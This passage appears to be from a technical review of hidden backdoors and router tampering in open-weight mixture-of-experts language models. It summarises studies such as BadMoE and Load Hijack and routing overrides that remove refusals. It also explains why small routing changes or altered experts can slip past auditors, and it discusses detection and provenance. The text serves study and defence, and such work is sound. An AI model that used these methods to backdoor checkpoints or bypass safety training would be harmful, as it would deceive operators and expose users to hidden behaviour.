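# Router tampering in open-weight mixture-of-experts models: hidden backdoors, detection and provenance

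## How routers work and how open-weight models reach their users

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A small learned component called the router, or gate, scores the experts for each token and picks which ones process it. Most of the largest open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, use this design.

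These models are distributed as checkpoints, which are files containing a model's weights and settings. A checkpoint often passes through several other parties between the laboratory that trained it and the company that runs it. Any of them could alter the router or the experts so that the model behaves normally until it receives a secret input. How hard such a change would be to notice depends partly on the arithmetic inside the model and partly on who handled the file.

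### Inside an MoE layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a router that chooses which experts process each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is a small, well-documented example. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), it has 32 layers with eight experts each, and two experts in each layer run for any given token. A token therefore uses only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters (its learned numbers). The purpose of this design is to save computation.

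At each layer the calculation for one token goes like this:

1. The token arrives as a hidden state $x$, a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes the token and its context as the earlier layers have processed them.
2. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_g$ that has one column per expert. The result is eight scores. In Mixtral that matrix is the whole router.
3. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ highest scores, here two, and sets the rest to minus infinity.
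4. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The two surviving scores become positive weights that add up to one, and every other expert gets a weight of zero.
5. The two chosen experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, with $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$:

$$y=\sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(xW_g))$$

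Some descriptions put the steps in another order. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tampered routers that slow down a server, describes applying the softmax to all the scores, picking the top $k$ and then rescaling the chosen weights to add up to one, which gives the same result. If a model skips the rescaling, its chosen weights add up to less than one, but it still chooses the same experts.

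Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router's scores. In these models, the layer adds the shared experts' output to the weighted sum above. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces shared experts to DeepSeekMoE and notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B dropped them. Tampering with the router's scores cannot switch a shared expert off.

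### A small change that swaps an expert

In this example, a layer has four experts and top-2 routing, and the second column of this table shows the scores for one token. Experts A and B run. The score of expert C then rises by 0.02, and everything else stays the same.

| Expert | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.729 | 2.00 | 0.727 |
| B | 1.01 | 0.271 | 1.01 | 0 |
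| C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.273 |
| D | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Expert B has dropped out, and more than a quarter of the layer's weighting now goes to expert C, which did not run before. The output barely changes if B and C compute similar things, but it may change a lot if someone has altered C. The changed output then feeds into the next layer, where it can shift that router's scores too.

A small change can cause this jump only when two scores are nearly tied. If C had started at 0.50, its score would have had to rise by more than 0.51 to displace B. Harmless differences, such as rounding, can also change the outcome of a near-tie, so a token that takes a different path in two copies of a model is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

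Papers on MoE backdoors track such shifts with routing mass, the share of the router's weighting that goes to a given set of experts. The set is usually the target experts, to which an attacker wants to send certain inputs. Routing mass can be measured before or after the top-k cut, and the results can differ considerably. Zhang and colleagues add up the softmax probabilities before the cut. With C as the only target expert, that figure rises only from 0.202 to 0.205 in the example, so an auditor who watched it alone could easily miss the swap. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on planting backdoors in MoE models, adds up the weights after the cut, and by that measure C rises from 0 to 0.273.

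Wrong routing is harder to spot in Mixtral because most of its experts have no obvious job. Jiang and colleagues ran text from several domains through the model and found that papers on physics and mathematics, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code and the spaces that indent a line each often went to the same expert. Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more than chance predicts. At layer 15, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the domain, against 12.5% for random assignment. These patterns don't let a reader tell from a router which expert should process a sentence about medicine.

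Developers usually shape routing during training by penalising uneven use of the experts, or by adjusting a bias on each expert's score, so that a few experts do not receive most of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deployed model typically runs with a fixed router and without this constraint.

### How small the router is

Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has a router with 4,096 × 8 weights. The routers have 1,048,576 weights in total, roughly 0.002% of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 2 megabytes of a checkpoint of more than 90 gigabytes. A single expert in a single layer consists of three 4,096 × 14,336 matrices and has 168 times as many parameters as all 32 routers combined.

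Newer models have many more experts, so their routers are larger, but still a tiny fraction of the model's weights. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, 61 layers and 256 routed experts per layer. Even if every layer had a router, the routers would total about 112 million weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Because the router is so small, altering only its weights leaves more than 99.9% of the checkpoint unchanged, so a spot check of a few files or layers could miss it. But an auditor who has the original can compare every router weight very quickly, and anyone with the weights can record which experts process each token. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) relies on that access to observe routing directly.

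### Which open-weight models are MoE models

At the top of the range, nearly all of them. The newsletter ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* puts every major frontier open-weight language model of 2025 and 2026 in this class. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports an almost unanimous move to MoE among the leading Chinese models. (Hugging Face is the company that runs the main public site, or hub, for sharing models.)

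Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 are all MoE models, with 2.8 trillion, 1.6 trillion and 744 billion parameters respectively, according to *LLM Architecture Gallery* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. American developers use the design too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 128 experts per layer and runs four of them per token, according to Li. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* records the addition of Meta's Muse Spark Open, an MoE model with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026. The number of experts has risen steeply since Mixtral, which has eight. Kimi K2 has 384 per layer and runs eight of them, and Kimi K3 has 896 and runs 16.

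Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). These figures probably understate the reach of the much larger models discussed here, since running one takes powerful hardware and a single download may supply a service with many users.

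### From the developer to the operator

A developer trains a model and uploads the checkpoint files to a hub. Some operators (the companies or individuals who run the model) download those files directly, but many use a version that someone else has modified.

Fine-tuners train the model further on their own data, for instance to make it better at coding. They may publish a complete new checkpoint or only an adapter, a small file of weight changes to apply on top of the original. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes one such adapter, BTL-3, which is made for Qwen3.6-27B and aimed at coding agents. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that needs relatively little compute because it stores the changes to a large matrix as the product of two small ones. Adapters can also change the router, and Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train their altered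 routers.

Quantizers store the weights at lower precision so that the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. This is nearly essential for models with a trillion parameters. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites one such build, NVIDIA's version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. An operator who downloads this build relies on both companies. Other uploaders convert a checkpoint to a different file format, merge it with another model, or post a copy. Finally, the operator loads the files into serving software such as vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

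Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and other people have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. These figures come from the autumn edition of Hugging Face's survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), published on November 30, as reported by the news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The summer edition, quoted by Constellation Research, reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day and ranked Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Large companies also release derivatives. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones.

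According to the same summary of the summer report, 85.6% of models on the hub have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A stranger who uploads a tampered model will therefore probably reach almost nobody. A tampered model is more dangerous if it comes from a redistributor whom people already trust, or from someone who has taken over that redistributor's account.

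### Three places to tamper

An attacker can alter a checkpoint after its publisher has finished with it and before the operator loads it. It could happen on a mirror site, in a company's internal file store, or on the hub if the attacker gets into the publisher's account. This is the easiest case for the defender, because an unaltered copy should match the publisher's file bit for bit. The operator can detect any change by checking a digital signature, or by comparing the file's fingerprint with one obtained separately from the file.

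Researchers have mostly studied the case where a redistributor alters the model while doing something useful. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a clean model, plants the hidden behaviour through fine-tuning, and uploads the result as a harmless or improved version. The attacker can read and change every weight, but cannot influence the original training and has no special access once the model is deployed. Zhang and colleagues assume much the same attacker but restrict the changes to the router. They call this attacker a malicious publisher, but "redistributor" is more accurate because the attacker starts from somebody else's clean checkpoint.

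The defender has an original to compare with here too, but an honest derivative also differs from the original. Quantization changes almost every number it is applied to, and full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A difference alone therefore does not prove tampering. The auditor has to decide whether the stated modification would produce the differences found, which is much harder than finding them.

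The last possibility is that the original publisher tampered with the router. In that case, a clean version may never have existed outside the publisher's own systems, and a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the publisher meant to release. Outsiders also cannot check the model by training an independent copy, because that would take a great deal of computing power and the recipe for the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this recipe.

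In all three cases, the change need not be in the router's own weights. Wang and colleagues freeze the router, alter two little-used experts and the attention layers, and search for an input that the existing router already sends to those experts. Zhang and colleagues say that this attack also poisons the router, which does not match Wang and colleagues' own description. An auditor who compared only router weights would catch Zhang and colleagues' attack but find nothing wrong in Wang and colleagues' model.

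### Backdoors, and what "undetected" can mean

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a rare word or a particular string of tokens at the start of a prompt. The attacker must balance two competing aims, preserving the model's performance on ordinary inputs and making it reliably produce the planted behaviour on triggered ones.

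Researchers report the second aim as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If a model is meant to label hostile film reviews positive whenever the trigger is present, and does so for 98 of 100 such reviews, the rate is 98%. Zhang and colleagues want to overload one processor rather than change the answers, so they instead count how many of the triggered tokens' expert assignments go to the target experts. Both measures require knowing the trigger, so a defender who has only a suspicious checkpoint cannot calculate them.

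The meaning of "undetected" varies in this literature. Wang and colleagues call their backdoor stealthy because it stays mostly inactive on inputs without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues require the altered router to treat ordinary inputs almost as the clean one does. Both standards describe how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, so a model could meet either and still fail a serious inspection.

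A claim about detection would be more useful if it specified who is looking and what they can see. A customer who reaches the model through a chat window sees only inputs and outputs. An operator has the weights and can log the routing and monitor the hardware. Monitoring the hardware could reveal the attack of Zhang and colleagues, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but measurably slows the server when the trigger arrives. A hub scans uploads in bulk and can spend little effort on each, while a research team might spend weeks on one model.

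An auditor's task depends on whether they have a trusted reference, a copy of the original model that they have reason to believe is unaltered. Checking a plain re-upload against this copy is trivial, because the two should be identical. Comparing a fine-tuned version with it at least shows which weights changed. An auditor who has no trusted reference must recognise a backdoor from the suspect model alone, without knowing for certain how the model originally routed tokens.

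Claims also differ in what they count as a detection. Finding that a file has changed establishes much less than showing that the change is malicious, which establishes less than recovering the trigger. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of benign models would raise about 1,700 false alarms across 170,000 benign derivatives of Qwen, and a person would have to investigate each one. A test that catches current backdoors may also fail against an attacker who has a copy of the test and can adjust the model until it passes.

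Cryptographers use "undetectable" in a much stricter sense. A backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one noticeably better than guessing, even if the tester knows the general method but not the secret. Establishing this requires a proof, because an experiment can only show that the particular tests tried have failed. The proof holds only for the kind of access it assumes. A backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model may be obvious to someone who can read its weights.

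## What a changed router can do by itself

An attacker who wants to misdirect tokens in an MoE model, or to change what the experts do with them, can alter four main things:

- The router's weights determine the scores. Zhang and colleagues changed only these.
- The experts' weights determine what each chosen expert computes. Wang and colleagues altered two experts in one layer, as well as the attention layers.
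- The routing settings fix, among other things, how many experts run for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) examines the loss of safety when operators lower that number to save time, for example by running six, four or two experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of the usual eight.
- The code that runs the router carries out the top-k selection. It belongs to the serving software, although some checkpoints come with their own. BadSwitch, a backdoor method from *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025), needs control of this code to confine triggered inputs to certain experts. When Wang and colleagues ran an adapted version with ordinary routing code, its attack success rate stayed below 16% on every model and task.

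Changes earlier in the model can also redirect tokens. A router scores experts using the hidden state it receives, so altered attention layers can change which experts it selects even when its own weights exactly match the original.

### Choosing among existing experts

If someone alters only the router's weights, every expert still computes the same function as before, and the layer can only combine the experts' outputs differently. There are still many possible combinations. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts per layer and about 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> possible paths through all 32 layers for a single token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six of 64 experts, which gives 74,974,368 possible selections in one layer.

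If the routing weights for a token change from $G(x)$ to $G'(x)$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y=\sum_i\big(G'(x)_i-G(x)_i\big)\,E_i(x)$$

In the earlier four-expert example, replacing expert B with expert C changed the output by roughly 0.27 times the difference between their outputs. The effect of a router change therefore depends on how much the experts already differ.

In models that do not rescale the chosen experts' weights, the router has slightly more control because it also sets how strongly those experts count relative to the rest of the network. *SafeStart* lists DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE among these models. When six of 64 experts run, their weights can add up to anything from about 9%, if all the scores are equal, to nearly 100%.

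### A limit on the effect of altered experts

When someone has altered the experts as well, routing determines how much of the alteration gets through. Wang and colleagues put a limit on this in the current version of their paper. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the output of target expert $i$ for a given token, and let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that the router gives that expert after the top-k cut. If the routing and the incoming hidden state stay the same, the layer's output changes by exactly the sum of $\alpha_i\Delta_i$ over the target experts that run. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

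$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert\;\le\;\Gamma\,m$$

Here $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ is the size of the change in the layer's output, $m$ is the routing mass on the target experts, and $\Gamma$ is an upper bound on the size of the change in any single target expert's output.

In the same example, if someone has altered expert C so that its output for this token shifts by 10 units, the alteration has no effect before C's score rises, because C has no routing mass. Afterwards C's mass is 0.273, so the layer's output shifts by 2.73 units. To shift the layer's output by 5 units, an attacker would have to raise C's mass to 0.5 or make the change in C's output almost twice as large.

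The limit equals the exact effect when there is one target expert, but it can be far too high when there are several. For example, if two altered experts each have a weight of 0.5 and each shift by 10 units, the formula gives a limit of 10, but the actual effect is zero if the shifts are in opposite directions.

The inequality has several limitations, most of which Wang and colleagues point out. It covers one layer, and later layers may amplify or damp the change. It leaves out the effect of their altered attention layers, which change the hidden state before it reaches the router. It also gives only an upper bound, so a high routing mass does not guarantee that the model produces the answer the attacker wants.

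Low average routing mass also doesn't show that a model is safe. In Wang and colleagues' altered OLMoE, a small open model, adding the trigger raised the average probability on the two target experts before the top-k cut only from 1.92% to 2.21%, but it raised their share of the layer's routed output from 0.53% to 4.17%. One of the two experts ran about four times as often, and its output was about five times as large when it ran. The inequality applies to one token at a time, but the averages cover every token in the prompt, so they can hide a large effect on a few tokens.

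The inequality does not help when only the router has changed. If nobody has altered the experts, every $\Delta_i$ is zero and so is the limit, however badly the router misdirects tokens. The risk then depends on whether the experts already contain something harmful that a different selection would bring out.

### Whether refusals depend on routing

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer many of them. If the refusal behavior were concentrated in a few experts, a router that avoided those experts could make the model answer without adding any knowledge.

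Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, tested this by overriding the routers' choices in four models as they ran, leaving all the expert weights unchanged. They used JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They also report an attack success rate, but here it is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, with no trigger involved.

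The table shows their results. SAFEx and SteerMoE are earlier methods that switch selected experts on or off. The researchers applied the same override of five routers to every request in the "one fixed change" column, and searched for a separate override for each request in the last column.

| Model | Unaltered | SAFEx | SteerMoE | One fixed change | Separate change per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
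| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15% | 31% | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | 46% | 73% | 68% | 91% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 7% | 14% | 34% | 86% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7% | 39% | 46% | 37% | 88% |

The fixed change matters most for tampering because a checkpoint has one set of router weights for all its users, and nobody can search for a new route each time a request arrives. The result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the strongest of the four models. The other three gained about 30 percentage points.

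Two checks make the DeepSeek result more convincing. Random overrides of five routers raised the rate only to 24%, so disruption alone does not explain the result. A fixed change the researchers found using a different set of requests still raised the rate to 69%.

The change also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56% to 34%, although scores on a general question-answering test hardly moved. An operator who ran a few mathematics problems through a model with this change always on would probably notice the drop.

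*SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.2% of the total (48 layers of 128 experts), lowered the model's refusal rate by 22%. *SAFEx* concludes that safety depends disproportionately on a few specialised experts.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of routing more cleanly in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE to refuse disguised harmful requests, after which 99% to 100% of its replies were harmless, depending on the disguise. They then made the tuned model use the original model's expert choices while it read each prompt. With the same tuned weights, the share of harmless replies fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the apparent improvement had come from sending these requests to different experts.

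How much a model's refusals depend on its router seems to be determined by how its developer trained it. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which they held the routing fixed while repairing the experts most involved in the failures, and adjusted the router only afterward. That version lost just 4 to 6 points in the same test, which also shows that borrowed routing does not by itself severely weaken a model's refusals.

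The repaired experts made up 10% to 15% of each layer. Restoring the original weights in only those experts cut the harmless share from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. So the safety training was fairly concentrated, but in many more than a dozen experts.

In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt, not the models or their software. They added text chosen to shift the routing, and the average attack success rate on seven models rose from 7.1% to 69.3%. Text optimised on one model also raised the average on five related models from 27.7% to 61.2%. They attribute the attack's success to safety behaviour being concentrated in a small group of experts. But the added text affects attention and all later computation as well as routing, and they also selected it to discourage refusals directly. The rise to 69.3%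 is therefore good evidence that these models are fragile, but weaker evidence that routing is the reason.

### Evidence that refusal is spread more widely

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RASET* that the router mostly picks experts by subject, and that those experts then produce the refusal. They dispute the idea that routers send harmful requests to special refusing experts. They compared the routing of refusals with that of compliant answers to the same requests, told models to refuse harmless requests, and paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. In all three comparisons, the routing changed much less than it did when the topic changed.

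The researchers then fine-tuned between five and eight experts in each of five models, less than 1% of the parameters, while keeping the router frozen. The models gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test requests on average. The figure was 50.5% when the researchers counted only coherent, specific and on-topic answers, against 12.9% for the best rival method. Their explanation is that forcing tokens to the wrong experts may remove a refusal but often leaves irrelevant or garbled text in its place.

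This is a serious objection to treating every lost refusal as a harmful answer, but it is not conclusive. The comparison included SAFEx and SteerMoE but not the method of Jiang, Huang and colleagues, whose judge was also told to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific details. And the fine-tuning result shows that changing a few experts is enough to remove refusals, which doesn't rule out that changing the routing is also enough.

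Other work suggests that experts do not divide simply into safe and unsafe ones. *GateBreaker* (2025) found that some experts in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20B and of DeepSeek-MoE-16B contributed more to safety than others, but concluded that a dedicated safety expert may not exist. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of a 320-billion-parameter model, cites work by Marbut and colleagues in which the refusal signal did not correspond to expert routing. They took this as a sign that attention plays a substantial part in refusals, and changing the router does not change the attention weights.

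*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* reaches a similar conclusion for Mixtral, describing safety-relevant routing as "subtle" and "distributed". It counts each expert in each layer separately, for 256 in all. Of these, 216 ran about equally often on harmless and harmful prompts, 22 ran clearly more often on harmless prompts, and 18 ran clearly more often on harmful ones.

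The study then switched off five of the experts that favoured harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. With five experts chosen by a different measure, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The two starting figures differ by 10, about as much as the effects. In the first run, 18 replies went from refusal to compliance and 8 went the other way. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The second run's split of 15 to 3 would arise by chance much less often.

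This was a student's course project with only ten prompts of each kind in the routing analysis, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies. It also does not really contradict them, because most experts can behave alike on harmful and harmless prompts while a particular combination of them still makes refusals fail. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found such combinations in Mixtral too, though it answered 40% of the harmful requests before they changed anything.

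These experiments make it likely that changing which experts the router selects, without altering the experts themselves, is enough to make some models produce harmful text. They are much weaker evidence that refusal sits in a few identifiable experts that an auditor could monitor. Most of the models were small by current standards. The largest that Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested was Mixtral, which has less than a fiftieth of the parameters of Kimi K3.

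### From a running model to a checkpoint

All the routing overrides described above took place while the model was running. A tampered checkpoint would have to store the change in the router's weights and keep it dormant until a trigger appeared. That this would work is an inference. No published study appears to have changed only the router's weights, tied the change to a trigger and produced harmful text. Several have done part of it:

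| Study | What changed | Stored in the weights? | Needs a trigger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Huang and colleagues | Expert choices | No | No | Harmful answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Router | Yes | Yes | Slower server |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts and attention | Yes | Yes | Planted answers |

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes another partial test, in the opposite direction, on a system whose experts are small adapters trained on unsafe answers. Freezing those experts and training only the router that combines them, using safe answers, made the system respond safely. So router weights can store a choice between safe and unsafe behaviour, at least when the experts are built for that purpose. Liang and colleagues found that training only the router of an existing model did not produce stable refusals.

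Ordinary fine-tuning also changes routing, and the checkpoint includes those changes. According to *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), models route harmful inputs quite differently after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

The missing step is difficult. An override replaces the router's choice outright, whereas altered weights have to produce that choice from the hidden state. Since each score in the basic design is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, the router can treat triggered tokens differently only if the trigger changes their hidden states in a way that a weighted sum can distinguish. Zhang and colleagues' altered routers do respond to a trigger, so this is possible for their purpose. But they needed only to crowd tokens onto experts that share a processor, whatever those experts computed. Removing a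 refusal requires selecting suitable experts in several layers at once while keeping the answer coherent.

However, a trigger would reduce one of the main drawbacks, the loss of mathematical ability that Jiang, Huang and colleagues measured. The loss would affect only triggered requests, so an operator testing the model on ordinary inputs would not see it.

Even if the attack worked, it would suit some aims much better than others. Refusals are an unusually easy target because the model can already produce the content it refuses to give. An attacker who wants the model to produce a particular web address or false statement on cue cannot get it by rerouting unless the existing experts happen to produce it. Altering the experts is not always enough either, since Wang and colleagues forced ordinary inputs through their altered experts and never got the planted reply.

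A hidden switch in the router would be useful mainly against a model that somebody else runs, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune their own copy to remove refusals. Xu and colleagues got harmful answers from unaltered models with added text alone, but a switch might work more reliably and keep working after the operator had blocked known jailbreaks.

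## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in mixture-of-experts models

A backdoor needs both a planted behaviour and a condition that switches it on. The published attacks on MoE models differ mainly in where they store the condition. BadMoE, by Wang and colleagues, stores it in altered experts and attention layers. Load Hijack, by Zhang and colleagues, stores it in the router's weights. BadSwitch and a recent attack on image classifiers instead rely on a rule in the code that runs the model. This matters when assessing a downloaded checkpoint, because a success rate measured with custom code may not apply to the weights alone.

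### Altered experts behind an unchanged router

Wang and colleagues attacked the open models Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. In one layer of each, they picked two experts that the router seldom chose on the task they wanted to corrupt. They fine-tuned those experts and the attention layers but left the router frozen. The trigger was a short string that the router already tended to send to the two experts. Ordinary inputs for the task rarely reach them, so the changes should have little effect without the trigger.

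Two experts are easy to overlook when, across all layers, Mixtral has 256, OLMoE has 1,024 and DeepSeek-MoE-16B has 1,728, not counting its shared ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the attack worked in nearly every Mixtral layer tested, so an auditor can't narrow the search to a few layers.

The current version covers five tasks. In three, the model assigns a label: the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news item or the emotion in a tweet. In the other two, the model writes freely, and the backdoor either slants its reply or makes it refuse to answer. The attack success rate was above 98% on most of the 15 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for Mixtral on tweets, at 61.6%.

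The earlier version reported 91.6% for that pair. Some of the drop may come from stricter counting. In the earlier version, attacks that had clearly failed still scored about 50% on a two-label task and about 25% on a four-label task. A model with no backdoor would get those scores if, for example, reviews that were already positive counted as successes for an attacker who wanted "positive". In the current version, a failed attack can score close to zero.

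However, the difference in counting is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The weakest attack on Mixtral in the earlier tweet test scored 42%. Even if that entire score came from tweets whose correct label was already the planted one, BadMoE would still have changed the answer on about 86% of the rest. Wang and colleagues also changed how they choose the experts and the trigger, so the newer test was not a repeat of the earlier one.

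Each of these backdoors is built for a single task. The attacker guesses what the operator will use the model for, and the fine-tuning that plants the backdoor also trains the model for that task. This setup matches a redistributor who offers, for example, a ready-made review classifier. The experiments are weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants.

The backdoor still worked after some changes to the inputs. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues planted it in OLMoE using short film reviews and then tested it on much longer ones, and the success rate fell by less than 2 points. When they reworded the instructions given to Mixtral, BadMoE still succeeded on 98.4% of reviews but only 74.6% of news items. An operator's wording can therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, though not reliably.

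### How much the routing contributes

The earlier version also compares BadMoE with a plain backdoor, BadNet, in the same models. BadNet uses a rare word as its trigger, and in this comparison it changed only the attention layers. The table gives that version's attack success rates for two of the models.

| Task | Mixtral, BadNet | Mixtral, BadMoE | OLMoE, BadNet | OLMoE, BadMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
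| Short film reviews | 98.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| News topics | 93.0% | 100% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Long film reviews | 50.0% | 98.4% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Tweets | 54.0% | 91.6% | 77.3% | 99.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 0% | 85.5% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Questions about a passage | 27.1% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 99.5% |

On short reviews, the plain backdoor did almost as well as BadMoE. An attacker can therefore put a working backdoor in an MoE model without modifying a router or an expert, and an auditor who checked only those parts would miss it. On long reviews, the plain backdoor scored 50%, which probably means it had no effect. It also almost never worked on dialogue summaries, while BadMoE usually did.

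However, BadMoE differs from the other method in that it alters experts as well as attention layers and uses a trigger chosen for its routing. To separate the effects of these differences, Wang and colleagues trained the same experts on news topics with a rare word as the trigger. On Mixtral, the success rate was 93.0% with altered attention alone, 96.0% with altered experts and a rare word, and 100% with the chosen trigger. On OLMoE, the corresponding rates were 82.4%, 89.4% and 100%. Using two random experts instead of little-used ones made even less difference, with success rates of 99.4% on Mixtral and 98.6% on OLMoE.

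So the routing helped on this task, but most of the attack's success did not depend on it. It could contribute more on the harder tasks, where the plain backdoor failed. One result for tweets suggests this. When the researchers altered every expert in the layer and used a rare word as the trigger, the attack badly hurt DeepSeek-MoE's ordinary performance and largely failed on Mixtral, so altering more experts evidently doesn't make up for a poorly matched trigger.

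The current version includes two more direct tests of cause and effect, each on 200 inputs. In the first, Wang and colleagues restored the clean versions of the altered experts and gave the model triggered inputs. In the second, they used inputs without the trigger and forced the router to send the tokens to the altered experts. The planted behaviour appeared 0 times out of 200 in each test. If the true rate in either test were 1.5% or higher, a result of 0 out of 200 would occur less than 5% of the time.

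The first test shows that this model needs the altered experts, because the changes to the attention layers could not produce the planted reply without them. This is consistent with BadNet, which works through attention alone on the easier tasks, because fine-tuning can store a behaviour in whichever weights are being trained. When Wang and colleagues included two experts in the training, the behaviour came to depend on those experts.

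The second test shows that reaching the altered experts is not enough to trigger the backdoor, so the experts must also depend on something the trigger produces in the hidden states. An auditor who ran ordinary prompts through each expert in turn would therefore miss the backdoor in BadMoE.

The measured shift in routing is also small. The trigger raised the average routing mass on the two target experts, measured before the top-k cut, by 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points. The 0.29-point rise is the OLMoE result described earlier, where the experts' share of the layer's routed output rose much more.

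These are averages over the whole prompt. If a two-token trigger in a 100-token prompt raises the routing mass on its own tokens from 2% to 22% and leaves the other tokens unchanged, the average rises by only 0.4 points. A shift of half a point could therefore reflect a large change on the few tokens that matter, but it could equally mean that routing plays a minor part.

BadMoE shows that two altered experts can hold a backdoor that stays mostly idle on ordinary inputs for the task. Its trigger works with the router's existing preferences, which makes the backdoor somewhat more effective. The tests do not support the broader claim that the router was hijacked.

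### Why later papers say that BadMoE alters the router

Zhang and colleagues state that BadMoE poisons the router as well as the experts, but the current version of the BadMoE paper rules this out.

The confusion most likely comes from the earlier version, which Zhang and colleagues cite by its old title. Its descriptions of which weights are trained do not quite agree. One passage says that training updates only the selected experts, but the formula next to it also covers the model's "non-expert parameters", which, taken literally, include the router. A later passage on implementation narrows the phrase to the attention layers and says that the researchers deliberately avoided changing the router. The introduction to the method also says that the attack leaves the routing mechanism intact.

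On the most natural reading, then, the researchers froze the router in both versions, and only the wording changed.

The mix-up is understandable for another reason: BadMoE's altered attention layers can change which experts run even though every router weight matches the original.

### A secret condition in the router's weights

Load Hijack is much closer to router tampering in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues changed only the router weights of Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE to slow down the servers running them.

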